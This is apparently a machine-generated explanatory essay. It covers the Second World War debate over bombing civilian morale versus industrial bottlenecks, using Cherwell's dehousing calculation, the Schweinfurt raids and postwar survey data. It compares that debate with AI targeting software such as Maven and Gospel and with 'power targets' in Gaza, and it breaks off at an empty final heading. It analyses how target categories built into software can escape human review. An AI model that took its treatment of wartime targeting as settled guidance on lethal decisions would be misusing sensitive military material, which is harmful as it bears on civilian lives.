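# Strategic Bombing's Morale and Production Debate and AI-Generated Target Lists

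## How bombing targets were chosen in the Second World War and how software now proposes them

Strategic bombing aims to win a war, or to change an enemy government's policy, through air attack alone. *Strategic Airpower 101* (Devereaux, 2022) distinguishes it from tactical airpower, which helps an army or navy win a battle, and operational airpower, which shapes a campaign by, for example, cutting bridges and railways. Aircraft cannot hold or govern ground, so an air force that tries to win alone must decide what to bomb. From the 1920s until 1945, British and American airmen argued over whether to break civilian morale, meaning civilians' willingness to keep working for and supporting the war, or to wreck selected parts of the enemy's economy. Armed forces now also use software to analyse data and propose or rank targets for people to approve. It does this far faster than any wartime staff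 could.

### The two schools

The best-known advocate of attacking morale was Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. Douhet reasoned that defenders could never find bombers in the vast sky, so the bombers would reach any city. Explosives, fire and gas would then do so much harm that the people would force their government to make peace. In 1928 he predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war within a month. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through most of the 1920s, argued along similar lines. In 1918 the British air minister, William Weir, had told him that he wanted to see a German town burn in "a really big fire" (quoted in Venable, 2026, *Reconceptualizing Strategic Attack*). Arthur Harris, who took over RAF Bomber Command in February 1942, had a slower process in mind, which required only that enough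 civilians stop working, not that they turn on their government as Douhet expected. Harris wanted "the destruction of German cities, the killing of German workers", and *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) describes the aim as "dehousing" and demoralising the people who made Germany's weapons.

The economic school took shape in the 1930s at the Air Corps Tactical School, the US Army's college for air officers. Its instructors taught that a modern economy is an interconnected web, and that bombers could nearly halt arms production by destroying a few points on which many industries depend. Such a point is a bottleneck, a small part of an economy whose loss planners expect to halt much larger parts. The theory called for precision bombing, meaning attacks aimed at chosen installations, in daylight so that crews could see to aim. American airmen trusted the Norden bombsight to be accurate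 from high altitude, and generals such as Carl Spaatz and Ira Eaker brought the doctrine to Europe in 1942.

Both schools had a reason besides the evidence to believe that bombing could win wars on its own. As Devereaux points out, only that claim could justify an independent air force with its own budget and generals.

### From 1921 to 1945

Jurists from six countries met at The Hague in December 1922 and drafted rules for air warfare within three months. The rules allowed bombing only of military objectives, such as arms factories and military supply lines, and forbade attacks meant to terrorise civilians. No government ratified them. According to Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, the states did not want to restrict a weapon with so much untested potential. In 1929, British staffs began to study the industries of possible enemies, according to the official American history, *The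 Army Air Forces in World War II*. In a July 1939 paper, the Air Ministry acknowledged that industry had "vital spots", but warned that an enemy would probably guard them well and that other factories could often take over their work.

When war came that September, Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities. The RAF then tried precision attack, although the British are usually described as area bombers and the Americans as precision bombers. German defences shot down too many aircraft by day, and crews could find nothing smaller than a town at night. Bomber Command still spent 1940 and 1941 attacking U-boat facilities, oil plants and railway centres, Harrison and Voth note, while German raids on Britain killed some 41,000 people in the year to July 1941.

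On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", as quoted in the commentary *Area bombing*. This policy, known as area bombing, meant attacking a built-up district as a whole to harm its people, housing and industry together. Harris arrived after the directive and inherited a policy that the RAF had reached by stages.

Harris's first great success came at Lübeck on the night of 28 March 1942. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the official Canadian history, he picked the port because crews could find it easily, few guns defended it and its old timbered houses would burn. About 234 aircraft attacked. Over 90 per cent of the buildings they destroyed or badly damaged were homes, leaving 15,000 people homeless. At Rostock a month later, Bomber Command used both methods together. On each of four nights, part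 of the force attacked the Heinkel aircraft works from low level while the rest bombed the town. The air staff were also divided. John Slessor, an assistant chief, complained that only three of Bomber Command's twenty-nine priority targets bore directly on the German aircraft industry.

In January 1943 the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint committee of British and American service heads, met at Casablanca and approved a directive for both bomber forces. The first sentence of the directive, set out in *The Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943), gives equal weight to two aims. One was to wreck Germany's armed forces, industry and economy by degrees, and the other was to wear down civilian morale until Germans could no longer resist effectively. The directive then ranks types of installation and industry in order of priority: submarine yards, the aircraft industry, transport, oil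 plants, and other war industry. Morale is not on that list and is mentioned again only in the instructions on Berlin and on daylight raids. Commanders who favoured attacking morale and those who favoured attacking industry could both accept this text, and both groups carried on as before.

American bombers began daylight raids on German fighter and ball-bearing plants in the summer of 1943 and suffered heavy losses, while the RAF continued to burn cities at night. In 1944, long-range escort fighters made daylight bombing over Germany practicable. Harrison and Voth report that the bombs dropped on Germany averaged 7,000 tons a quarter until early 1943, more than 50,000 in the following year, and 225,000 from the spring of 1944. In the last phase, the Allies bombed transport on a vast scale, and the British and American efforts roughly converged before Germany surrendered in May 1945.

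American "precision" bombing covered wide areas. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) uses the phrase "precision pattern bombing", in which a formation lays a spread of bombs around an aiming point. From twelve raids early that year, the planners derived a standard of 100 bombers for every circle of 1,000 feet in radius, an area of about 72 acres. When smaller targets proved too hard, the Americans shifted to cities. According to Venable, the US Army Air Forces aimed 6.6 per cent of their bomb tonnage in 1944 and 1945 at "city areas" and 27 per cent at railway marshalling yards. She accepts that crews who bombed blind may have hit civilians around such targets, but treats that harm as unintended. The official historians concede that by late in the war the sheer weight of American attack had made the line between pinpoint and area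 bombing "a shadowy one". The British and American air forces differed more in what they aimed at than in what they hit. American planners had also listed morale as a target, ranking it fourth in their first war plan against Germany, of August 1941.

### Six steps from aim to result

Douhet called the choice of objectives "the most difficult and delicate task in aerial warfare". In practice it was several tasks, done by different people. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* shows who did each task in the 1943 case of German ball bearings, from the first order to the final plan.

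1. Aim: what the attack should achieve. The Combined Chiefs set this at Casablanca. The planners who worked from their directive took "fatally weakened" to mean weak enough for Allied armies to invade the Continent.

2. Target system: which group of related targets to attack together for one effect. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, had handed this question in December 1942 to what became the Committee of Operations Analysts. It consisted of officers, officials and a few eminent civilians, among them a historian and a banker, and had no specialist in industrial engineering. For each industry the members asked how much Germany needed at a minimum, how much it could make, what stocks and substitutes it had, and how long a loss would take to reach the front. They placed ball bearings second, after aircraft factories. Plants at Schweinfurt made about half the Axis supply,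 and the committee believed that nobody could usefully stockpile bearings.

3. Target list: the particular plants, with the information attached to each. The committee had written of some sixty targets. After consultation in England the number stood at seventy-six, in six systems. Submarine yards and bases, which the committee had ranked seventh, rose to first place, probably because of the shipping crisis in the Atlantic. A second committee then worked out how many bombers each target would need.

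4. Review: whether to accept the choice. British and American specialists in London went through the analysts' report and called it "a magnificent piece of work". The Ministry of Economic Warfare, Britain's centre for economic intelligence, found parts of it superficial, but on ball bearings it agreed. Harris endorsed the finished plan, with a reservation about submarine bases, and the Combined Chiefs approved it on 18 May 1943.

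5. Attack. The US Eighth Air Force, based in England, bombed Schweinfurt later that year. The plan demanded immediate follow-up raids on the remaining bearing plants, but the bomber force had grown too slowly to carry them out.

6. Damage assessment: finding out what an attack hit, what it destroyed and what effect that had on the enemy. The raids destroyed up to half of Schweinfurt's capacity. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official inquiry into the results of the bombing, nevertheless found no sign of "any measurable effect on essential war production", in the words that Harrison and Voth quote. Germany had bearings to spare and moved what remained to the uses that mattered most.

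The steps overlapped, since reviewers saw the industries before the final list existed and the plan again afterwards, but separating them shows where the error occurred. The entries on the list were correct. The Schweinfurt plants were where the analysts placed them and made what the analysts said they made. The analysts chose the wrong system to attack because they misjudged stocks and substitutes. Review did not catch the mistake because the British experts shared the Americans' belief.

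### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software is also called an AI decision-support system. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With decision support, a person is supposed to choose, approve or veto. The systems may describe sensor data, predict what an enemy will do, or recommend a course of action, and many do more than one of these. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang warn that the word "support" implies that the software improves human judgement, which it does not always do.

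Discussions of targeting software often mention three systems. Maven is an American programme that began in 2017 to sort drone video and now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. Gospel is an Israeli system that, according to press reports, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, also Israeli, reportedly marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure is a count of strikes. It doesn't show how many of the targets Maven had proposed, how many were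 correctly identified, or how their loss affected Iran. Developers are trying to make the process even faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project and the concerns about who governs such software agents.

### How far the comparison goes

Most known targeting software looks for military objects or persons, such as a ship, a base or a suspected fighter. The airmen of 1943, by contrast, were arguing about whole societies and economies, and about which parts of them were essential to fighting a war. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues had found few details of AI being used for strategy; most reported cases concerned running a campaign or a single engagement.

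Venable gives a reason to think the gap is smaller than it looks. She would call an attack strategic only if its planners chiefly meant to affect the enemy's political level, such as leaders or the civilian population. A raid on a tank factory would be operational, because its purpose is to destroy tanks. By that test, only about 6 per cent of the American bombing effort was strategic, and the rest has much in common with today's hunt for military objects. However, her figures do not cover Bomber Command, whose city raids were half of the dispute. Planners also needed a theory of how the German economy worked to choose even an operational target such as a bearing plant, whereas recognising a missile launcher requires no such theory.

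The steps can still be compared, because anyone who attacks from a list must settle the same six matters or leave one to chance. So far, software has helped most with the third step, making the list. Doing one step well does not make up for doing another badly, as the work of the Committee of Operations Analysts showed. Its method was more systematic than anything American planners had used before, yet the official historians judge that its priorities came no closer than earlier lists to what the Strategic Bombing Survey later recommended. The plan of August 1941 had put electric power and transport first. The committee left out power and ranked transport ninth, although the historians think power might well have deserved a high place and call the eventual attack on transport decisive.

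They blame a shortage of reliable information, which led the committee to rely on guesswork and analogies from American industry. Its members did not know how large Germany's reserve of machine tools was, or how far the oil, rubber and nitrogen plants depended on one another. A drone camera can locate every one of those plants without showing how they depend on one another or how many machine tools are in reserve.

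## Bombing to break morale

Planners needed to know how an economy fits together to pick a bottleneck, but to attack morale they needed a theory of how frightened people behave. Douhet expected despair to lead to revolt and then peace, while Harris expected it to lead to absence from work and then lost output. Both theories required bombing to cause despair and despair to change what people did, but people can hate a war and distrust their leaders and still go to work.

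Area bombing could also cut output without lowering morale, by burning workshops and breaking water mains. A fall in production after a raid is therefore weak evidence that morale has broken.

### The case for attacking morale

Nobody could test either theory between the wars, but there was one encouraging precedent. In 1918 German morale had crumbled amid hunger and strikes, and revolution had followed. Harrison and Voth note that public opinion attributed part of this to the Allied blockade. If shortages could bring down a government, bombs might do it faster. In his 1919 report on his own force's raids on Germany, Trenchard put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times the material effect. By the 1930s the public in most countries expected air raids to kill huge numbers of people and terrorise the survivors.

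In February 1942 the argument was more practical. Precision attack had failed by day and by night, and bombing was one of the few ways to show the Soviet Union that Britain was fighting Germany at all. In Harrison and Voth's reconstruction of the reasoning behind the area bombing directive, the best way left to hold down German production was to destroy workers' districts and their public services. Harris and Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, both stressed the psychological effect. This argument is harder to dismiss than Douhet's, because under it the raids would achieve something even if they only made people tired and late for work.

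### Lindemann's dehousing minute

The directive made morale the aim without showing that Bomber Command could break it. On 30 March 1942 Frederick Lindemann, who as Lord Cherwell was Churchill's scientific adviser, supplied a calculation. Cherwell and his staff often put numbers to questions that, as the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LINDEMANN FREDERICK ALEXANDER Vol2* (2024) observes, people had previously left to the military. His minute arrived while the army and navy were competing with the bombers for resources, and it gave the Air Ministry welcome support. Cherwell (1942), in *Estimation of bombing effect, 9/4/42*, the copy in the Air Ministry's files, reasoned as follows:

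1. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns showed that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A bomber flies about 14 sorties in its life and carries about 3 tons on each, or some 40 tons in all. It can therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
3. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. Suppose that half of their total load fell on built-up areas.
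4. Some 22 million Germans, about a third of the population, lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people. The great majority of them would lose their homes.

Half the load of 10,000 bombers is 200,000 tons, which would make 20 to 40 million people homeless at a rate of 100 to 200 people per ton. This calculation treats every ton as equally destructive, even though some bombs would fall on houses already in ruins.

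Cherwell wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. He noted that Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of its houses were demolished, and he estimated that Bomber Command could do ten times as much harm to each German town. He saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people", which was his most important conclusion but did not come from the arithmetic.

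Cherwell had good evidence for how many houses a ton of bombs destroys, but the research he drew on pointed against his view of what people do after losing their homes. The scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman were studying the raids on Hull and Birmingham, and Cherwell had sent questions to the research team and used the answers before the study came out. The Ministry of Home Security's *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham* (1942), dated eight days after his minute, put Birmingham's dead at 2,000, or 0.2 per cent of the population, and its seriously damaged houses at 18,000. It rated the interference with work and morale as low. The full survey, which appeared the next day, reported anxiety but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either town.

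Hull was also a doubtful guide to how bombing would affect 58 German towns. According to *Chapter XV* of a British official history, Birmingham could absorb damage and rehouse its people because the built-up districts around it could send help within hours. Hull had no such districts nearby and suffered more. Some German cities resembled Birmingham, though Cherwell could have replied that neighbouring towns could give little help if they were bombed too.

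Cherwell's best-known critics disputed his figures. Henry Tizard, a scientist who had long advised the government on air defence, expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that at most a quarter of the bombs would land on target. By Cherwell's method, those figures give 70,000 tons and 7 to 14 million homeless, about a third of the original estimate. Better navigation aids would also not be ready before 1943. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Tizard (1942) concluded that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who directed the navy's operational research, thought that Cherwell had overestimated the possible results by 600 per cent.

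In a letter to the air minister, *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*, Tizard accepted the policy on condition that Britain carried it out on a much larger scale. Cherwell (1942), in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, answered that even Tizard's low figures would mean catastrophe for Germany. He added that he had made his own calculation for the prime minister's benefit, not as statistical analysis. Inside the Air Ministry, Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, had already compared Cherwell's tonnage with a separate estimate by the RAF commander Arthur Tedder. He found little difference between them and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough to do decisive damage.

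The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to look into the dispute. In May 1942 he reported that if Russia held on land, he doubted whether Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of continuous and growing bombardment. Germany held out for three more years. Based on Harrison and Voth's tonnages, Allied heavy bombers dropped roughly 600,000 tons on towns, three times what Cherwell had assumed. By the end of the war, two fifths of urban housing in western Germany and West Berlin was gone. Three times the bombs had done perhaps half the predicted damage, so Cherwell's error was close to what Blackett had estimated. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of towns differ.

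### What area bombing did to output

Britain's own experience of being bombed should have made the planners more cautious. When German bombers hit a British city, electricity use immediately fell by 10 to 25 per cent, but it nearly always returned to normal within ten days. Coventry, the exception, took six weeks. A. V. Hill, a scientist and member of parliament, told the Commons that the worst month of the Blitz had reduced production about as much as the Easter holidays did.

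German cities suffered far heavier attacks and also recovered. The firestorm raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed about 40,000 people and destroyed more than 300,000 dwellings. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) puts the industrial loss at 1.8 months of production. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, at first expected six more such attacks to bring production down, and was astonished when output recovered.

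After the war, the Allied survey teams tried to measure how much output Germany as a whole had lost. The Americans related the weight of bombs dropped on each of ten cities to the months of output it had lost, then applied the average loss per ton to all area bombing. The British team used a stronger design, comparing 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely spared ones, month by month and industry by industry, from April 1943 to June 1944. If both groups would have grown at the same rate in peace, the gap between them measures the output lost to bombing. Output rose in both groups, but total output in the bombed towns ended up 13.7 per cent below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as in the spared towns. The shortfall in war production was only about 6 per cent, and it narrowed over time. The British team concluded that German managers were learning to shift the losses onto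 civilian goods.

Harrison and Voth set out both teams' estimates for the whole country, as percentages of the output that Germany would otherwise have achieved:

| Period | US estimate, all production | British estimate, all industry | British estimate, war industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1943, first half | 9.0 (whole year) | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 1943, second half | | 10.5 | 6.9 |
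| 1944, first half | 17.0 (whole year) | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 1944, second half | | 9.0 | 2.6 |

The US column does not separate arms from other goods, so it does not measure how much the German forces lost. The British war-industry figure for late 1944 is partly conjecture because the team assumed that the pattern of the first half of the year had continued.

Comparing towns can also misstate the damage in either direction. If raids on Essen deprive a factory in a spared town of parts, output falls in the comparison group as well, and the method understates the damage. It overstates the damage when firms move orders from a bombed town to a spared one. Even so, the 6 per cent includes losses from burnt-out workshops and broken gas mains as well as absent workers, so low morale can have caused only part of it. Harris's chain did reduce output, but by far less than the destruction of the cities would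 suggest.

### Despair, resistance and surrender

Between March and July 1945, the American survey's Morale Division also asked more than 3,700 Germans how they had felt during the war. They came from 34 cities, including seven that bombers had never attacked. Bombing had lowered morale, but people from heavily bombed towns were no more demoralised than people who had been through lighter raids. The survey called this "diminishing returns". Some interviewees may have exaggerated their disillusion because they were talking to officials of a power that had just defeated them. But people in every town had the same reason to exaggerate, so this would not explain why morale was no lower in the heavily bombed towns.

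An undated Hoover Institution commentary calls it a myth that strategic bombing had little effect on German morale, and it is right about how Germans felt. After the Hamburg raids, angry citizens confronted party officials, many of whom hid their badges, and people stopped saying "Heil Hitler". In October 1943 the security service recorded people saying of the Allies, "They are going to finish us". But the bombing was meant to change what Germans did. Wartime German documents, as the US survey summarised them, described defeatism but no active opposition, and the survey concluded that "depressed and discouraged workers were not necessarily unproductive workers".

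In *Terror Targeting*, a 1999 article for US Air Force officers, Ash argues that people keep going as long as they trust their leaders and feel that they share a purpose, and that living conditions matter less than either. Area bombing attacked living conditions, and German and Japanese civilians went on working as those conditions collapsed. Ash's explanation fits the facts, but it risks being circular, since the best sign that people still share a purpose is that they haven't given up.

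Adena and her co-authors have re-examined how Germans acted under bombing, using records of treason trials in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, the Nazi court for political crimes. The nearly 2,000 defendants faced charges for anything from defeatist remarks and leaflets to sabotage and plots to kill Hitler. The records show roughly when each person's resistance began, so the researchers could match it with local bombing.

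In Harrison and Voth's sample of 911 cities, slightly under half had been bombed at least once, and these accounted for 86 per cent of the cities with any resistance. Among the bombed cities, the chance of a resistance group forming was 7.6 per cent in a month without bombing and 17.6 per cent in a month with it. Those figures alone do not prove that bombing caused the resistance, because bombers favoured big industrial cities, which also had more communists and more factories worth sabotaging.

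Adena and colleagues therefore looked for differences in bombing that had nothing to do with local politics. They first used the range of the B-17, the main American bomber, which could reach about 985 kilometres from its English bases with a full load. Bombers hit just over half of the towns within that range and fewer than one in ten beyond it. By comparing towns just inside and just outside the range, the researchers estimate that doubling the tonnage raised the number of new resistance cases by about 12 per cent. They also used the wind, which shortened the bombers' range and sent them to nearer towns on gusty days. This method gave an estimated increase of 4.8 per cent for the same doubling. They believe the true effect lies between the two estimates.

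The link between bombing and resistance barely changes when the researchers allow for the number of arrests, and in most cases the arrest came in a later month than the offence. This suggests that the link isn't just a result of the Gestapo arresting more people after a raid. The finding looks sound, and it contradicts the view that low morale had no effect on behaviour. It also agrees with the US survey more than it first appears to, because if twice the bombs bring 5 to 12 per cent more resistance, returns diminish steeply here as well. Good radio reception also increased resistance, at far lower cost. The researchers calculate that a moderate improvement in the BBC's signal across Germany would have produced as much resistance as 25 per cent more bombing.

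They also found an effect that neither Douhet nor Harris had planned on. Among 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, each shot down an average of 1.9 Allied aircraft per month. After bombers first hit a pilot's home town, his monthly tally fell by roughly a quarter. His risk of death or capture also fell, which suggests he was taking fewer chances.

The increase in resistance fell far short of forcing a surrender. The accused were a tiny fraction of the population, and the researchers think bombing mainly prompted people who already opposed the regime to act. Leaflets and work slowdowns bring down a government only if many people join in, and the Gestapo had broken up every organised network before the war. Only the army officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 came close to taking power. The men who could have ended the war did not depend on public consent, and they fought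 on until Allied armies had overrun the country.

Adena and colleagues reply that the lack of a revolt reflects Nazi repression more than the effects of bombing. That is a fair reading of the history, but it doesn't vindicate Douhet's plan, which had to work against whatever government was in place. Free countries didn't behave as he predicted either. Ash notes that civilians in democracies and dictatorships held up about equally well, and the Blitz may even have increased support for the British government. The British were freer to act against their leaders than people under a dictatorship, but they mostly blamed the Germans.

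The best surviving argument for attacking morale is that Germany's leaders feared it would break. They remembered 1918 and did not know how much their people would bear. Harrison and Voth describe how that fear limited the resources the leaders moved from civilian life to the war. The leaders set up special repair staffs and had more furniture and textiles made for people who had lost their homes. They also spent heavily on the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets meant partly to lift spirits at home, whose cost was comparable in national terms to that of the American atomic bomb project. The bombing forced these choices even though it did not break civilian morale. Nobody has measured how much smaller the offensive could have been and still had the same effect, though Tizard had argued in 1942 that a far smaller one would tie down Germany's defences.

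### Punishment and denial

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape distinguished punishment from denial. Punishment means hurting civilians until their government gives in to spare them further harm. Denial means taking away the enemy's ability to achieve its aims by force, so that holding out gains it nothing. Douhet proposed punishment, while the American raids on ball-bearing factories were an attempt at denial. Area bombing combined the two, since its planners hoped the fires would frighten Germans into giving up and also keep them from making weapons.

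Pape concluded that punishment from the air rarely makes a government concede. The German case supports him, since area bombing caused misery and some brave, isolated resistance but did not bring about a surrender. As denial, it reduced German war production by a few per cent. Japan is the hardest case for his view because it surrendered within days of the atomic bombs, but historians still dispute how far the bombs caused the surrender.

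Whether an attack counts as morale bombing depends on how it is supposed to work, and the choice of building may not reveal that. An air force can bring down an office tower to destroy a headquarters inside it or to frighten everyone who sees it fall.

### "Power targets" in Gaza

That ambiguity is central to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies largely on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, several of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. They said the Israeli military classes residential towers, and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices, as "power targets". Three who had helped to plan or carry out such strikes in earlier operations said the strikes were meant to hurt Palestinian society so that it would put "civil pressure"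 on Hamas. Such bombing is punishment in Pape's sense, and the reasoning is close to Douhet's.

The Israeli military counted 1,329 power targets among the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war. One source recalled being told in earlier offensives to look for high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". Sources said that until October 2023 the rules required the building to be empty when it was struck. The magazine found at least two cases after that in which bombs brought down whole residential towers without warning.

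The Israeli military replied that it follows international law and "attacks military targets and does not attack civilians". It said that Hamas deliberately places its fighters and equipment in civilian buildings, and pointed to the many warnings the military had given by telephone, text message and leaflet. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, had told reporters that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target, while acknowledging that the air force was hitting entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

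Both accounts can be true of the same tower, and Hamas may well have had an office on the tenth floor. The two sides dispute whether planners brought the building down because of the office or because of the effect on everyone else. The purpose matters because the law of war forbids attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. The sources' knowledge of that purpose comes mostly from earlier operations, so it is indirect evidence about 2023. One source said that in 2021 the army could have hit the Hamas element with a more accurate weapon but chose to topple the building. The comparison is useful because when the planned destruction far exceeds what the stated target requires, that target is probably not the whole reason for the attack.

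The same source thought that destroying the nine towers in 2021 "didn't work" because Hamas's leaders did not care about the buildings or the civilians. That is one man's judgement, but in Germany too, the people being bombed had no means of making their leaders stop fighting.

The role of software is less clear. The magazine links Gospel, the Israeli system that proposes structures as targets, to the homes of suspected fighters, but none of its sources describes the system selecting power targets. The military described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. One source saw the drive to generate them automatically as a continuation of the "Dahiya doctrine", an Israeli approach from the 2006 Lebanon war that calls for overwhelming force against civilian infrastructure so that the population will press armed groups to stop. Suchman, in a commentary for the AI Now Institute, likewise treats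 the software and the looser bombing rules as parts of one system. That is a reasonable reading of the campaign, but it does not prove that a program chose the towers.

The danger does not depend on the answer. Targeting software needs a description of what to look for, and people supply it. If they define a category as "buildings with a link to an armed group", a program can return every tower where the group has half a floor of offices. The list could then be perfectly accurate, meaning that every entry is what the list says it is. An officer who opened a single file would find a true statement about an office on the tenth floor. The file would not mention the hope that frightened residents will turn on Hamas, because planners had already acted on it when they decided that such buildings should count as targets.

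In 1942 the aim was written in the directive, and Cherwell had put his reasoning on paper, so Tizard and Blackett could examine it and object. Before people can argue about a target category in the same way, someone must ask why the category exists and what evidence there is that the people it frightens can change their leaders' minds.

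## Bombing to stop production, and how economies substitute

Harris tried to cut German output by burning the districts where workers lived. The instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School hoped to cut output by destroying a few dozen bottlenecks. Whether bombing bottlenecks works depends on what the surviving factories do when they lose a supplier.

### The industrial web

The Air Corps Tactical School never set out its theory, which historians call the industrial web, in a single document. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) reconstructs it from lecture notes and course texts. In 1939 Muir Fairchild, who taught bombardment at the school, told students that a modern economy depends "upon the integrity and continued functioning of each one of its individual elements". In practice the instructors looked for a few basic industries, such as electric power, transport and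 steel, although Fairchild's claim, taken literally, makes every factory a bottleneck. Fairchild thought economists and statisticians should study the targets in peacetime.

Fairchild drew some of his evidence from the United States during the First World War, when industry sped up to meet military orders and ran into rising prices, fuel shortages and congested railways, even though it was not being bombed. He took this as a sign of fragility, although industry had kept going.

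The instructors expected economic collapse to break the people's will as well as stop arms production, so their aim was close to Douhet's. But they disagreed with him about attacking civilians directly. Some found it repugnant, and they also argued that its effects would be temporary and would leave a country's capacity to make war intact.

In August 1941 four former instructors, Harold George, Kenneth Walker, Laurence Kuter and Haywood Hansell, wrote the theory into the first American plan for an air war against Germany, known as AWPD-1. The text, *Victory Plan (Part B)*, lists 154 targets: 50 power stations, 47 points on the railways and canals, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 plants making aircraft, aluminium or magnesium. The four men asked for 6,860 bombers, a third of them for the power stations.

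The planners calculated that the loss of 50 stations would remove 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity. Together with serious damage to oil and transport, they wrote, this would "in all probability cause the collapse of the German military and civil establishment". Their own figures give reason to doubt this. Industry used 80 per cent of the electricity. If the stations had been running at full capacity and Germany had cut off every other user first, the remaining 60 per cent would have given industry three-quarters of its former supply. Officials could then have cut power to furniture factories before arms plants. The planners' partial answer was that attacks on selected switching stations could cut off whole manufacturing districts.

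In the passage on aluminium, they also noted that German manufacturers, short of copper, were making fittings from aluminium instead. This strengthened the case for bombing aluminium plants, but it also showed that German engineers would use another metal when one ran short.

The Allies never tested the plan's central idea. Its 1942 successor, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, still predicted that the loss of 37 power targets would bring industry largely to a standstill, but the Committee of Operations Analysts then left power out. Griffith later concluded in *Strategic Attack* that attacks on electricity do not achieve their stated aims. The only sound reason Griffith saw for them was to cut arms production in a war of attrition against a self-sufficient country. Wartime Germany fits that description fairly well, so whether attacking its power supply would have worked remains an open question.

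### The raids on Schweinfurt

Ball bearings suited the theory well, although AWPD-1 did not include them among its target systems. Almost every machine with a turning shaft used them, and half the supply came from Schweinfurt. Even after the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey agreed that Germany could not have made weapons without enough of them. Its summary report appears in Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*.

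The planners of the combined offensive wanted 300 bombers for the first attack. The Eighth Air Force attacked with fewer, and without waiting for long-range escort fighters, because its commanders feared that the Germans would notice the danger and scatter the plants. On 17 August 1943, by the Survey's count, 200 B-17s bombed Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. A second force attacked the Messerschmitt fighter works at Regensburg that day and lost 24 of its 146 aircraft. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers back to Schweinfurt. They lost 62, more than a quarter, and another 138 came home damaged. Hansell's memoir, in the chapter *Execution and Evaluation*, gives slightly lower losses for the two Schweinfurt raids, 34 and 60. No air force could sustain such losses, so the Americans suspended deep raids without escorts and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

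The bombing cut the Schweinfurt plants' production in September to 35 per cent of what it had been before the first raid. If plants elsewhere kept up their usual output, Germany's total supply of new bearings fell by about a third.

The German government then appointed a commissioner with priority for workers and materials. Designers changed equipment to use other kinds of bearing, firms drew on their large stocks, and managers moved production to scattered sites. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings, and Hansell thought the bombs had been too light to wreck the tools. By the autumn of 1944, output was back to its old level despite further raids. In this case, the Survey could find no measurable effect on essential war production.

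Hansell nevertheless called it a close call for the Germans. He described factories sending motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch bearings by the dispatch case. He also quoted Speer, who said after the war that continuous attacks would have critically weakened arms production within two months and stopped it within four. Harrison and Voth warn that it is hard to find any German source with a clear reason to tell the truth, and a narrow escape made Speer's recovery programme look more impressive. Speer's claim does not contradict the Survey's finding about the actual raids, because he was describing a continuous campaign that the Americans could not have flown in 1943.

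The aircraft industry recovered similarly. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants, and within weeks they had hit every known one. Yet the German air force took delivery of more aircraft in March than in January. Over the whole year it reportedly accepted 39,807, up from 15,596 in 1942. The bombers had mostly attacked plants making airframes, which had much more spare capacity than those making engines. But the raids drew German fighters into battles with the new American escorts, and by the spring the German air force could no longer oppose the bombers effectively. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the Survey's work on overall effects, later called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*, which is too harsh on the aircraft raids.

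A defender of industrial web theory could also reply that the Allies hardly tried it. Schweinfurt received about half of one per cent of the bombs dropped in the air war. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, puts the share for all factories and shipyards in Germany at 14 per cent. According to the theory, though, bombing a few plants should have been enough.

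### Olson's explanation

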